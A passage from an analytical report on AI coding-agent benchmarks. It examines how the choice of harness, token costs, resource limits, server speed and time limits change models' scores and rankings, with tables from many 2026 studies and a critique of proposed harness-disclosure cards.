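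The choice of tasks also limits the result. Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had different results when each ran in its native harness in an earlier test. These tasks make up 30% of the final set but only 9% of the original 256, so the average effect on ordinary work could be different.

Other tests of native harnesses mostly find small advantages or none. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in either alternative on the 391 easier tasks that Liu and Han could compare, with 90% intervals from about 0 to 4 points. Claude Code had no lead on the hard tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and 19 to 23 in the other three.

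*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, found a clearer advantage for native harnesses. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all did better overall in their native harnesses than in one the researchers wrote. The models did not run out of time or steps in the researchers' harness, so those limits don't explain the gap. However, Claude Code used more tokens than the researchers' harness, about 1.5 times as many with Opus 5 and 3 times as many with Opus 4.8. In the half of the test where the models did not have to optimise their agents, Opus 5 used about as many tokens in both harnesses, and the researchers' harness scored higher.

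*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) comes closer to isolating the advantage of a vendor's own harness, because it also tests models in another vendor's harness. On long AI research tasks, moving GPT-5.5 out of Claude Code raised its average score by 0.019 in Codex and 0.014 in OpenCode. Kimi K2.7 Code gained 0.055 in Moonshot AI's own harness and 0.046 in OpenCode. Most of the improvement came from leaving Claude Code, and the vendors' own harnesses added only 0.005 and 0.009 over OpenCode. When only the best of three attempts counted, each model's scores varied by at most 0.035 across harnesses.

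### Models trained in one harness

Training can make a model dependent on a particular harness. Developers of open models often train them on trajectories recorded in OpenHands, and the models may learn its conventions along with the programming. Thangarajah and colleagues tested models on SWE-bench Verified before and after such training. The table lists two of the trained models, each below its base model.

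| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, while its base model scored only 11 points lower. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training caused the dependence on the harness, because the trained models' scores varied more across harnesses than the base models' scores did.

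The other pair fits this explanation less well. SWE-Lego lost 15 points between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, and its base model lost 21. SWE-Lego's scores vary so widely mainly because OpenCode could not read its tool calls. Three of the four OpenHands scores in the table come from other developers' reports, so some of the gaps may come from the change of tester.

A second experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues gives better evidence, because they ran the tests themselves both before and after training. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on successful attempts at 576 tasks, recorded in Claude Code. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code (from 42.8% to 52.8%), but by only 3.8 points in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The model scored higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code before training, but lower afterwards.

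The trained model did not depend on every detail of the software, since it scored 54.6% in a newer version of Claude Code. If vendors train their own models in a similar way, those models could have an advantage in the vendor's own harness. The small differences for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that this effect is weaker in the strongest models, perhaps because they are trained on a wider range of tasks and tools.

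### What the harness costs

The harness can affect cost much more than it affects the score. The table compares the average cost of an attempt at the 45 hard tasks in Liu and Han's study. Where it lists two ratios, they come from two runs.

| Model | Most expensive harness | Cheapest harness | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | OpenCode | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | 1.7, 2.0 |
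| DeepSeek V4 Flash | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | Claude Code | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent and OpenCode (tied) | 1.08 |

Running GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code cost more than running it in OpenCode but improved its success rate little, if at all. The model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

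An agent resends its instructions and the conversation at every step, so the cost depends on the length of both and on the number of steps. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-swe-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took 88 steps per task, so its instructions and tool descriptions accounted for about 1.5 million of the 6.6 million input tokens. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, mini-swe-agent cost slightly more than Claude Code despite its shorter instructions, taking 141 steps to Claude Code's 104.

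Newer versions of a harness can use more tokens without raising the score. Liu and Han cite a study in which token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, with no significant gain in the score.

The connection between the model and the harness also affects the price. Many providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed for the same user. On Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks, open models cost far more to run in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* attributes the difference to a low share of cached input when Claude Code reaches the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. Claude Code might be much cheaper with a different connection.

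Vats and Golev report a far larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is probably too high. Their figures for Qwen 3.6 Plus work out to only about 750 tokens per turn in Goose, which is less than mini-swe-agent's short instructions alone. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out much of the repeated input. Vats and Golev say that differences in how tokens are counted may contribute to the gap.

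A counting error also distorted the first version of Arjmandi's study. Some harnesses include cached tokens in their input totals and others don't, but the software added them to both kinds of total. It could therefore record 1,950 input tokens when the real total was 1,000, with 950 from the cache. After the correction, deepagents cost 1.2 times as much as the native harness per solved task with GPT-5.5 and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus 4.8. Arjmandi checked these figures against what the providers charged. The OpenAI figures matched within 4%, but more than a quarter of the Anthropic spending was missing from the records. Depending on which harness caused the missing charges, the true cost ratio for Opus 4.8 could be from 0.7 to 2.3.

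A tight token budget can turn differences in token use into differences in score. In Liu and Han's first run on the larger task set, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 82.7% and 82.9% in all three harnesses. They then recalculated the scores, counting every attempt that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. The model's score fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-swe-agent. A limit enforced during the run might have had a smaller effect, because a harness or model given the limit in advance could have used fewer tokens.

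## Does the order of models survive a change of harness?

Testing whether a change of harness reorders models requires running every model in every harness, with several of each. Researchers published a number of these comparisons in 2026. In some, the ranking is the same in every harness, while in others the model that leads in one harness falls well behind in another.

### One order in seven harnesses

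Zheng and colleagues ran three models in seven harnesses on the 350 repository tasks of Claw-SWE-Bench, after removing the later commits that contained the fixes. Each pass rate is the average of three runs.

| Harness | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 81.7% | 73.1% | 62.8% |
| OpenClaw | 79.8% | 71.2% | 60.9% |
| Nanobot | 79.6% | 68.7% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 76.5% | 69.1% | 56.8% |
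| ZeroClaw | 76.1% | 69.7% | 58.3% |
| Meta-Harness | 74.9% | 65.7% | 45.1% |
| GenericAgent | 71.5% | 62.9% | 38.5% |

DeepSeek comes first, GLM second and Qwen third in every harness. The smallest gap between adjacent models is 6.4 points, in ZeroClaw. With 350 tasks and scores near 75%, a gap above about 4.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance, so the order is reliable. Meta-Harness is a version of GenericAgent that a program improved using results on these same tasks, so comparing it with the other harnesses is unfair, but leaving it out doesn't change the order of the models.

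The order of the models stays the same when the harness changes, but the gaps between them change a lot. For example, GLM leads Qwen by 10.3 points in Hermes and by 24.4 in GenericAgent.

A leaderboard that mixes harnesses could still get the order wrong. If it listed GLM in Hermes and DeepSeek in GenericAgent, GLM would rank first, 73.1% to 71.5%, although DeepSeek scores higher in every harness they share. GLM's run would have cost $389 and DeepSeek's $12. Of the 42 ways to put these two models in different harnesses, only this one reverses their order, and it gives GLM the best harness in the table and DeepSeek the worst.

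A badly connected harness can lower scores more. In the current revision of Zheng and colleagues' adapter test, OpenClaw with GLM-5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out its patch as text, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied because of small errors in line numbers or spacing. The full adapter let the model edit the files and then produced the patch itself, which cut these failures to under 1.5%. At 19.3%, GLM would rank below Qwen in any of the seven harnesses.

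*Beyond Final Scores* also found the same order in every setting, on 36 long AI research tasks with three runs each. Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5, which beat Kimi K2.7 Code, when all three ran in Claude Code, when all three ran in OpenCode, and when each ran in its vendor's harness. Opus's vendor harness is Claude Code, so Opus ran in only two different harnesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus led GPT-5.5 by 0.076 when both ran in Claude Code and by 0.057 when GPT-5.5 ran in Codex instead.

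The order was less stable with more models. Of the seven that Liu and Han tested on hard repository tasks, only the best and the worst kept their places when the harness changed.

### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra change places

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Finding the Right Fit*. They paired five models with four harnesses on three sets of tasks, and also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Every model ran at high effort, with one counted attempt per task. The table shows how many tasks each model solved out of the 63 in Terminal-Bench 4 that need no graphics processor.

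| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |

Opus 5 leads Astra by 5 tasks in OpenHands and trails it by 19 in Pi. Kimi K3 is fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro last in all four shared harnesses, so the correlation between the OpenHands and Pi rankings is still 0.7.

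How much of this could be chance? Treating the scores as independent gives these results:

- In OpenHands, Opus 5 leads by 7.9 points with a standard error of 8.9, so the lead is less than one standard error.
- In Pi, Astra leads by 30.2 points with a standard error of 8.5, or about 3.6 standard errors.
- The gap shifts by 38.1 points between the two harnesses. Its standard error is √(8.9² + 8.5²) ≈ 12.2, so the shift is about 3.1 standard errors.

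There is therefore good evidence that the choice between these two harnesses affects Opus 5 and Astra differently, but little evidence that Opus 5 is better in OpenHands. Astra could be slightly better there and have scored lower by chance.

The contrast between OpenHands and Pi is also the largest of the six possible among the four harnesses for this pair of models, and picking the largest exaggerates the effect of the harness. A test of whether the gap varies across all four harnesses avoids this problem. If the true gap were the same in every harness, variation this large would occur about 2% of the time. Moving from OpenHands to Pi also shifts the gap towards Astra on the other two sets of tasks, by 11 points on TUA-Bench, which covers general command-line work, and by 8 points on ALE-CLI, which covers professional tasks.

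#### Hung commands and early stops

Li and colleagues compared records of the same model attempting the same task in different harnesses. The models usually tried to fix their errors, so the outcome often depended on whether the harness reported those errors to them.

Pi sets no default time limit on a command. In 34 runs on Terminal-Bench and TUA-Bench, the last command never returned, and the model waited until the task ran out of time. Astra mostly avoided this by setting its own limit on 56% to 67% of its commands in Pi. In one TUA-Bench task, Kimi K3 started the image editor GIMP in a way that left GIMP waiting for input forever. In Pi, the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline and failed. In openJiuwen, the same mistake caused a timeout after 300 seconds. Kimi then found that its script never quit GIMP, checked the image and passed the task in 11 minutes.

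OpenHands has a different weakness. It stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action, and this ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi had kept sending a file edit without the text to insert. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

These faults explain Kimi's results better than they explain Opus 5's. Hung commands may account for part of Opus 5's drop from 36 tasks to 19, but the analysis is based on few matched runs. Errors at Kimi's provider also affected its score in Pi. They cut off 25 of its 62 runs on Terminal-Bench, and Li and colleagues counted these as failures.

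Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three sets of tasks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points over its next-best harness. That consistency makes luck an unlikely explanation. On ALE-CLI, Kimi ranked last of the five models in OpenHands but second in openJiuwen. openJiuwen is a toolkit rather than a finished product, so the researchers assembled the harness themselves. On two of the three sets, they had the harness show the model how much time was left, which may have helped. But on ALE-CLI, where the harness didn't do this, Kimi still scored 6.9 points higher in openJiuwen than in its next-best harness.

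#### Native harnesses in the same grid

Opus 5 got its best scores on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI with Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench, it got its best score with OpenHands and its second best with Claude Code. Astra never got its best score with Codex. Li and colleagues conclude that a vendor's own harness is not reliably the best choice.

The comparison puts native harnesses at a disadvantage, though, because it sets one native score against the highest of four others, and the highest of four noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. Comparing each native score with the average of the four gives a different result.

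| Tasks | Opus 5: Claude Code minus average | Astra: Codex minus average |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | +7.0 points | −0.6 points |
| ALE-CLI | +4.8 points | +1.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | +8.3 points | +1.6 points |

On average, Opus 5 does better with Claude Code than with a harness picked at random from the four, while Codex makes little difference for Astra. DeepSeek's harness didn't consistently raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores. With it, the model got its highest score on Terminal-Bench, by one task, and its lowest on the other two sets.

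In their native harnesses, Astra beat Opus 5 by four tasks on Terminal-Bench, which is less than one standard error, and by 2.0 points on ALE-CLI. Opus 5 beat Astra by 5.2 points on TUA-Bench.

### Ten models in seven harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the grid with the most models. It covers ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, with each combination run once. Only 81 of the tasks are software engineering. Another 65 are systems engineering, and most of the rest are business or research work. Each task gives partial credit for its parts, and the score is the average credit. The table gives the ranks of six of the ten models.

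| Model | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Hermes | Goose | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads in six harnesses, and Gemma is always ninth or tenth. Kimi K3 ranges from third in Hermes to ninth in Claude Code. The average correlation between two harnesses' rankings is 0.64 for all ten models. Without Sol and the two weakest models, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B, it is 0.04, so the ranking of the other seven in one harness barely predicts their ranking in another.

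Those seven models' averages over all the harnesses lie within 2 points of each other, and with 274 tasks a difference of about 3 points can easily be due to chance. Chance is therefore enough to explain most of the changes in rank in the middle. It is a less likely explanation for Kimi's low rank in Claude Code, where it scored 60.0, compared with 68.2 in Hermes. Yao and colleagues predict the score of each pairing from the model's and the harness's averages, and Kimi in Claude Code falls 7 points below its predicted score.

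Sol's steady lead depends on how the tasks are scored. If only tasks with full credit count, as on a pass-or-fail coding benchmark, Sol leads in just two harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes. Qwen3.8-27B leads in Claude Code and Codex, GLM-5.3 in OpenCode, GLM-5.3-Flash in Goose and Kimi K3 in Nanobot. Each of these leads over second place could be due to chance. But Sol is ninth in Claude Code, where it completes only 23.0% of the tasks, and its 8.8-point gap behind GLM-5.3 in OpenCode is unlikely to be chance.

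Qwen3.8-27B showed the largest harness effect in the grid, scoring 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. It scored lower in Goose because it often tried to call a file-reading tool that exists in OpenCode but not in Goose. The other models in Goose read text files through the command line, as that harness requires.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice among similar models does. Their evidence includes a test of three models, each in three harnesses, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each pairing. The minimal harness keeps the whole conversation and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one shortens the conversation and retries failed calls, and the full one also checks the model's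 work and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between harnesses is 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang and colleagues also compare each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and find that the order reverses in six of the nine cases.

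The harness does seem to affect scores, since every model gained at least 8.5 points from the minimal harness to the full one. But most of the variance between harnesses comes from the gain that all the models share, which can't change their order. GLM-5.1 gained 4.5 points more than the other two models, but 100 tasks are too few to distinguish that difference from chance.

The reversals are also weak evidence. No two models in the same harness are more than 5 points apart, and with two runs of 100 tasks, a gap would need to be about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. Three of the six reversals depend on a lead of one pass in 200 attempts.

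The two runs also never differ by more than one task in any of the nine pairings, although differences of three or four would be normal at a flip rate of 12%. Results for each task would show whether these models really are that steady.

The ratio of 7.8 depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard and built three harnesses to be different. The same calculation on the Claw-SWE-Bench grid gives 0.29, because the models there have very different scores. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, so the lower ratio doesn't refute it. But the claim is less surprising than it sounds, because similar models have little variance between them almost by definition.

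The results are the opposite on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Liu and Han report that its main results span 4.9 points when one model runs in five harnesses and 16.8 points when twelve models run in one harness. In *Does the Harness Matter?*, Huang and Sun (2026), who work on the benchmark, report differences of 18.0 points between models and 5 to 6 points between harnesses.

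Part of the difference arises because twelve scores naturally spread more widely than five. Allowing for this lowers the ratio of the two spreads from 3.4 to about 2.5, so models still matter more than harnesses here. These figures don't show whether the order of models would hold in another harness. The public leaderboard doesn't show this either, because its entries use different harnesses. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* lists seven, including Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code. A 5-point lead on that leaderboard could come from the harness alone.

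On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness improves results about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

#### Large harness effects with a stable order

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that changing the harness can change scores a lot without changing the order, even between closely matched models. They ran Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with thinking turned off, on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which an agent writes a whole program from scratch.

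| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.7-Max | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 45.1 | 42.9 | 2.3 |
| NanoHarness (the researchers' own) | 51.4 | 50.3 | 1.1 |
| OpenCode | 52.5 | 51.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Code | 52.8 | 52.3 | 0.4 |

Moving from mini-swe-agent to Claude Code raised the two models' scores by 7.6 and 9.5 points, and DeepSeek stayed ahead with both harnesses. Its leads are too small to show that it is the better model. The result is better evidence that the change of harness helped both models by similar amounts.

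To find out why, Hu and colleagues added six features to mini-swe-agent one at a time. Each feature changed both models' scores in the same direction. Helper agents designed for the task raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points and DeepSeek's by 4.5, while shortening the conversation lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9. Shortening probably hurt because it removed details the agent still needed. It helped most in Lewis's experiment, which used much smaller context windows.

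Whether a complex harness favoured strong or weak models depended on the task. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the more complex harness, OpenCode, beat mini-swe-agent by 6 points with the oldest Qwen model and by 2.7 with the newest, so it narrowed the gap between them. On ProgramBench, only the newest models of each family consistently gained from OpenCode, so it widened the gap between older and newer models. Changing the harness may therefore widen or narrow a model's lead, and it is hard to guess in advance which will happen.

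### Why the grids disagree

Whether two models keep their order when the harness changes depends on the average gap between them and how much that gap varies from one harness to the next. The table gives both figures for seven pairs from the grids above. The second figure is a standard deviation and includes some chance variation between runs.

| Pair, with the stronger model first | Source | Average gap | Variation in the gap | Harnesses that reverse the order |
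|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6-flash | Zheng and colleagues | 15.1 | 5.6 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 13.1 | 15.8 | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.1 | Zheng and colleagues | 8.5 | 1.4 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash | Yao and colleagues | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 | Yao and colleagues | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 of 7 |
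| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max | Hu and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1 of 3 |

If the gap between two models roughly follows a bell curve across harnesses, their order reverses in about 16% of harnesses when the average gap is one standard deviation, and in about 2% when it is two. Both pairs from Claw-SWE-Bench have average gaps well above two standard deviations. The pairs that reverse have average gaps smaller than one standard deviation, or only slightly larger.

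In most of these grids the gap varies by 1 to 6 points, but for Astra and Opus 5 it varies by 15.8. With 63 tasks and one run, chance alone would produce about 9 points of variation. Removing that by subtracting squares leaves about 13 points, still more than in any other row. Li and colleagues used very hard tasks that can run for up to eight hours, so there are more chances for a run to fail because a command hangs or the model stops early. Their result comes from a single benchmark and one pair of models, so a larger repeat with several runs per task would be valuable.

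#### Poor connections that look like interactions

Some of the variation comes from faults that a harness's developer or a tester could fix. Liu and Han found OpenCode to be the worst of three harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B, partly because it cut off long responses. In Harness-Bench, where Yao and colleagues set the output limit to the maximum each model supports, OpenCode was the best of seven for the same model. The output limit may explain most of the difference between the two results, although the tasks differ too.

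Testers sometimes have to adapt a harness before it gives sensible results. In *AutoLab* (2026), models in mini-swe-agent tended to submit their work too early on tasks that reward repeated improvement. For their comparison, the researchers gave the harness a new prompt that told models to keep optimising. The order of models might have been different with the original prompt.

The wide spread in *Pairing Matters* may have a similar cause. One kind of harness in that study follows fixed stages of search and repair, and the researchers left out its usual check against tests.

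A harness can change a model's results without being faulty. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of linked tasks. In mini-swe-agent, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 32 chains, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 39. No model had a higher pass rate in any other harness. But the share of chains in which GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests that had to keep passing rose from 26% in mini-swe-agent to between 36% and 62% in the other harnesses. Its tie with Sol may therefore depend on the use of mini-swe-agent.

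Averages over several benchmarks can hide a harness's effect on a model. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Kimi running in Codex does worse than expected on repository repair and better than expected on another benchmark, and the two differences cancel in the total.

### Would disclosing the harness help?

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark entry to include a Harness Card, which describes the harness under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. One test of the idea is whether the card would have revealed the problems that other researchers found.

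| Problem | Would the card reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Pi sets no time limit on commands | Yes, it asks for the time limit on each step |
| OpenHands stops after repeated failures | Yes, it asks for the stopping rule |
| Goose lacks the file-reading tool that Qwen expects | Partly: it lists the tools, but not how a model will react |
| A minimal adapter makes the model write its patch as text | Partly: it asks how the harness reads and checks output, but not how often this fails |
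| OpenCode cuts off responses at 32,000 tokens | No, it asks for the context limit but not the output cap |
| Two entries use different reasoning effort | No, it does not cover model settings |

The card would help with most of these and takes little effort to fill in. Its gaps are easy to fix. The required fields should include the output cap, the reasoning effort and the exact version of the harness. Zhang and colleagues report an output cap of 4,096 tokens for their own grid, but under the model settings and not on the card. That cap is tight for models that think at length and may have lowered all the scores. It would also be worth adding a count of runs that ended in a timeout, a cut-off response or an unreadable tool call, because such failures are easier to see in results than in a description.

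Even with a complete card, a reader can't correct a score for the harness. Subtracting a fixed number of points would work if each harness added the same amount to every model's score. Liu and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified entries, using nine cases in which two models had each run in the same two harnesses. In six cases, the score difference between the harnesses varied significantly with the model, even after correction for nine tests. In two cases, the two models did better in different harnesses. The researchers conclude that no fixed correction can recover a ranking of models from these entries.

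Zhang and colleagues propose a minimum experiment of two models in two harnesses. This is the right kind of test, but it needs far more tasks than their own grid had. If scores are near 50%, results are independent, and each model runs each task once in each harness, the standard error of the change in the gap between the models is 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks that is 10 points, so the experiment would reliably detect only changes of at least about 28 points. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 780 tasks, or fewer with repeated runs and a task-by-task comparison.

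Testing in two harnesses can also mislead if the results happen to agree. Astra beat Opus 5 by 11 tasks in DeepSeek Harness and by 8 in openJiuwen, so a tester who used only those two might have called the order settled. A tester who used OpenHands and Pi instead would have reported a reversal.

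## Do hardware, time limits and speed scoring change the order?

Even with the same tasks, harness and model settings, scores can change with the machine the agent works on, the machines that run the model and, in benchmarks that reward fast code, the machine that times the code. Few studies have checked whether these hardware differences also change the order of models.

### Memory and processors for the agent

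Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on their own cluster and got scores that didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) traces the mismatch to how the cluster enforced each task's memory and processor allowance.

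A container has a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit, and the system kills any container that exceeds its limit. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommends, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard used a service that let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. The post gives figures for three of them.

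| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented spurious crashes. It added little to the score because most runs that crashed under the strict limit were not on track for a correct solution anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic's explanation is that the extra resources let agents use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

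The task bn-fit-modify shows how a memory limit could favour one model over another. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which works under both tight and generous limits.

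However, Anthropic rigorously tested only its own models, so the study shows that resources change scores but not that they change the order of vendors. More resources helped all of these models, by differing amounts that the post does not list. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the two set-ups are documented and match. This caution is sensible when different testers produced the scores, but less necessary when both models ran on the same machines.

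Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tested more vendors in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2 with the official memory and time limits and again without them, five times each. Removing the limits raised each model's score by roughly 5 to 10 points. Because the gains differed by at most about 5 points, removing the limits could reorder only models that were already within about 5 points of each other.

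Published scores are a bigger problem, because vendors don't all use the limits. According to Gupta and colleagues, the published Terminal-Bench 2 figures for Qwen models come from runs without limits, while other vendors keep them. If Qwen models gain as much without limits as the closed models did, a table that combines both kinds of figure gives Qwen an advantage of 5 to 10 points.

Infrastructure can also change which tasks are scored. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477 tasks, counting the other 23 as failures would lower its score by 3.2 points.

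### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory allowances in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a large surplus of each, then chose reasonable settings that did not affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, devised the method and also ran these experiments. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

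Time and output limits that rarely affect most models may have lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output cap. A setting that raises the cap to 128,000 tokens might have helped, but the maintainers had not switched it on.

Version 4.0 also dropped eight tasks and repaired 19, so a comparison with version 3.0 can't show whether the new limits changed the order. The maintainers now treat any change in the agent's resources as a new major version that requires fresh runs, so scores from different set-ups don't appear on the same leaderboard. This matters because first place on the Terminal-Bench 4.1 leaderboard that Snorkel AI displays leads a tie for second by 5.4 points, which is no larger than the effect Anthropic measured.

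### Time limits

Under a time limit, a model's score depends on how fast it responds as well as how well it works. If an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, halving the speed of the model's servers has almost the same effect as halving the limit. Gupta and colleagues report that server speed alone can change Terminal-Bench 2 scores by 5 to 10 points. A limit can also cut off an attempt that already contains a working solution. This happened in 11 of the 32 deepagents runs that Arjmandi stopped at 20 minutes.

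*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the order can depend on the time allowed. It tested six models on 25 tasks in which the agent improves the software that trains or runs AI models, for example by compressing the memory that a video generator uses. Smaller tasks had a 12-hour limit and larger ones had 24 hours. The agent could submit many solutions, and its best valid score counted.

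On each task, the best of the six models gets a rank score of 100, the next gets 80, and the last gets 0. The table shows the averages for the top two models at three points in the same runs.

| Time used | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the limit | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| 50% of the limit | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| All of it | 75.2 | 91.2 |

Astra leads at first, but Opus 5.5 leads from the halfway point. Astra's early lead averages only about a quarter of a place per task, which could easily be chance with one run of 25 tasks. Opus 5.5's final lead is better supported. It won 17 tasks to Astra's 6, and two equally good models would split 23 wins at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time. A tester who stopped after a quarter of the time would probably have missed that lead and might have ranked Astra first.

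A longer time limit kept raising scores after the overall order of the six models had stopped changing. Hu and colleagues found the same order at every later point they checked, even though 135 of the 150 runs improved in the second half. In one run, a Qwen model's best score stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then rose to 8.58. Two individual tasks still changed leader in the last quarter.

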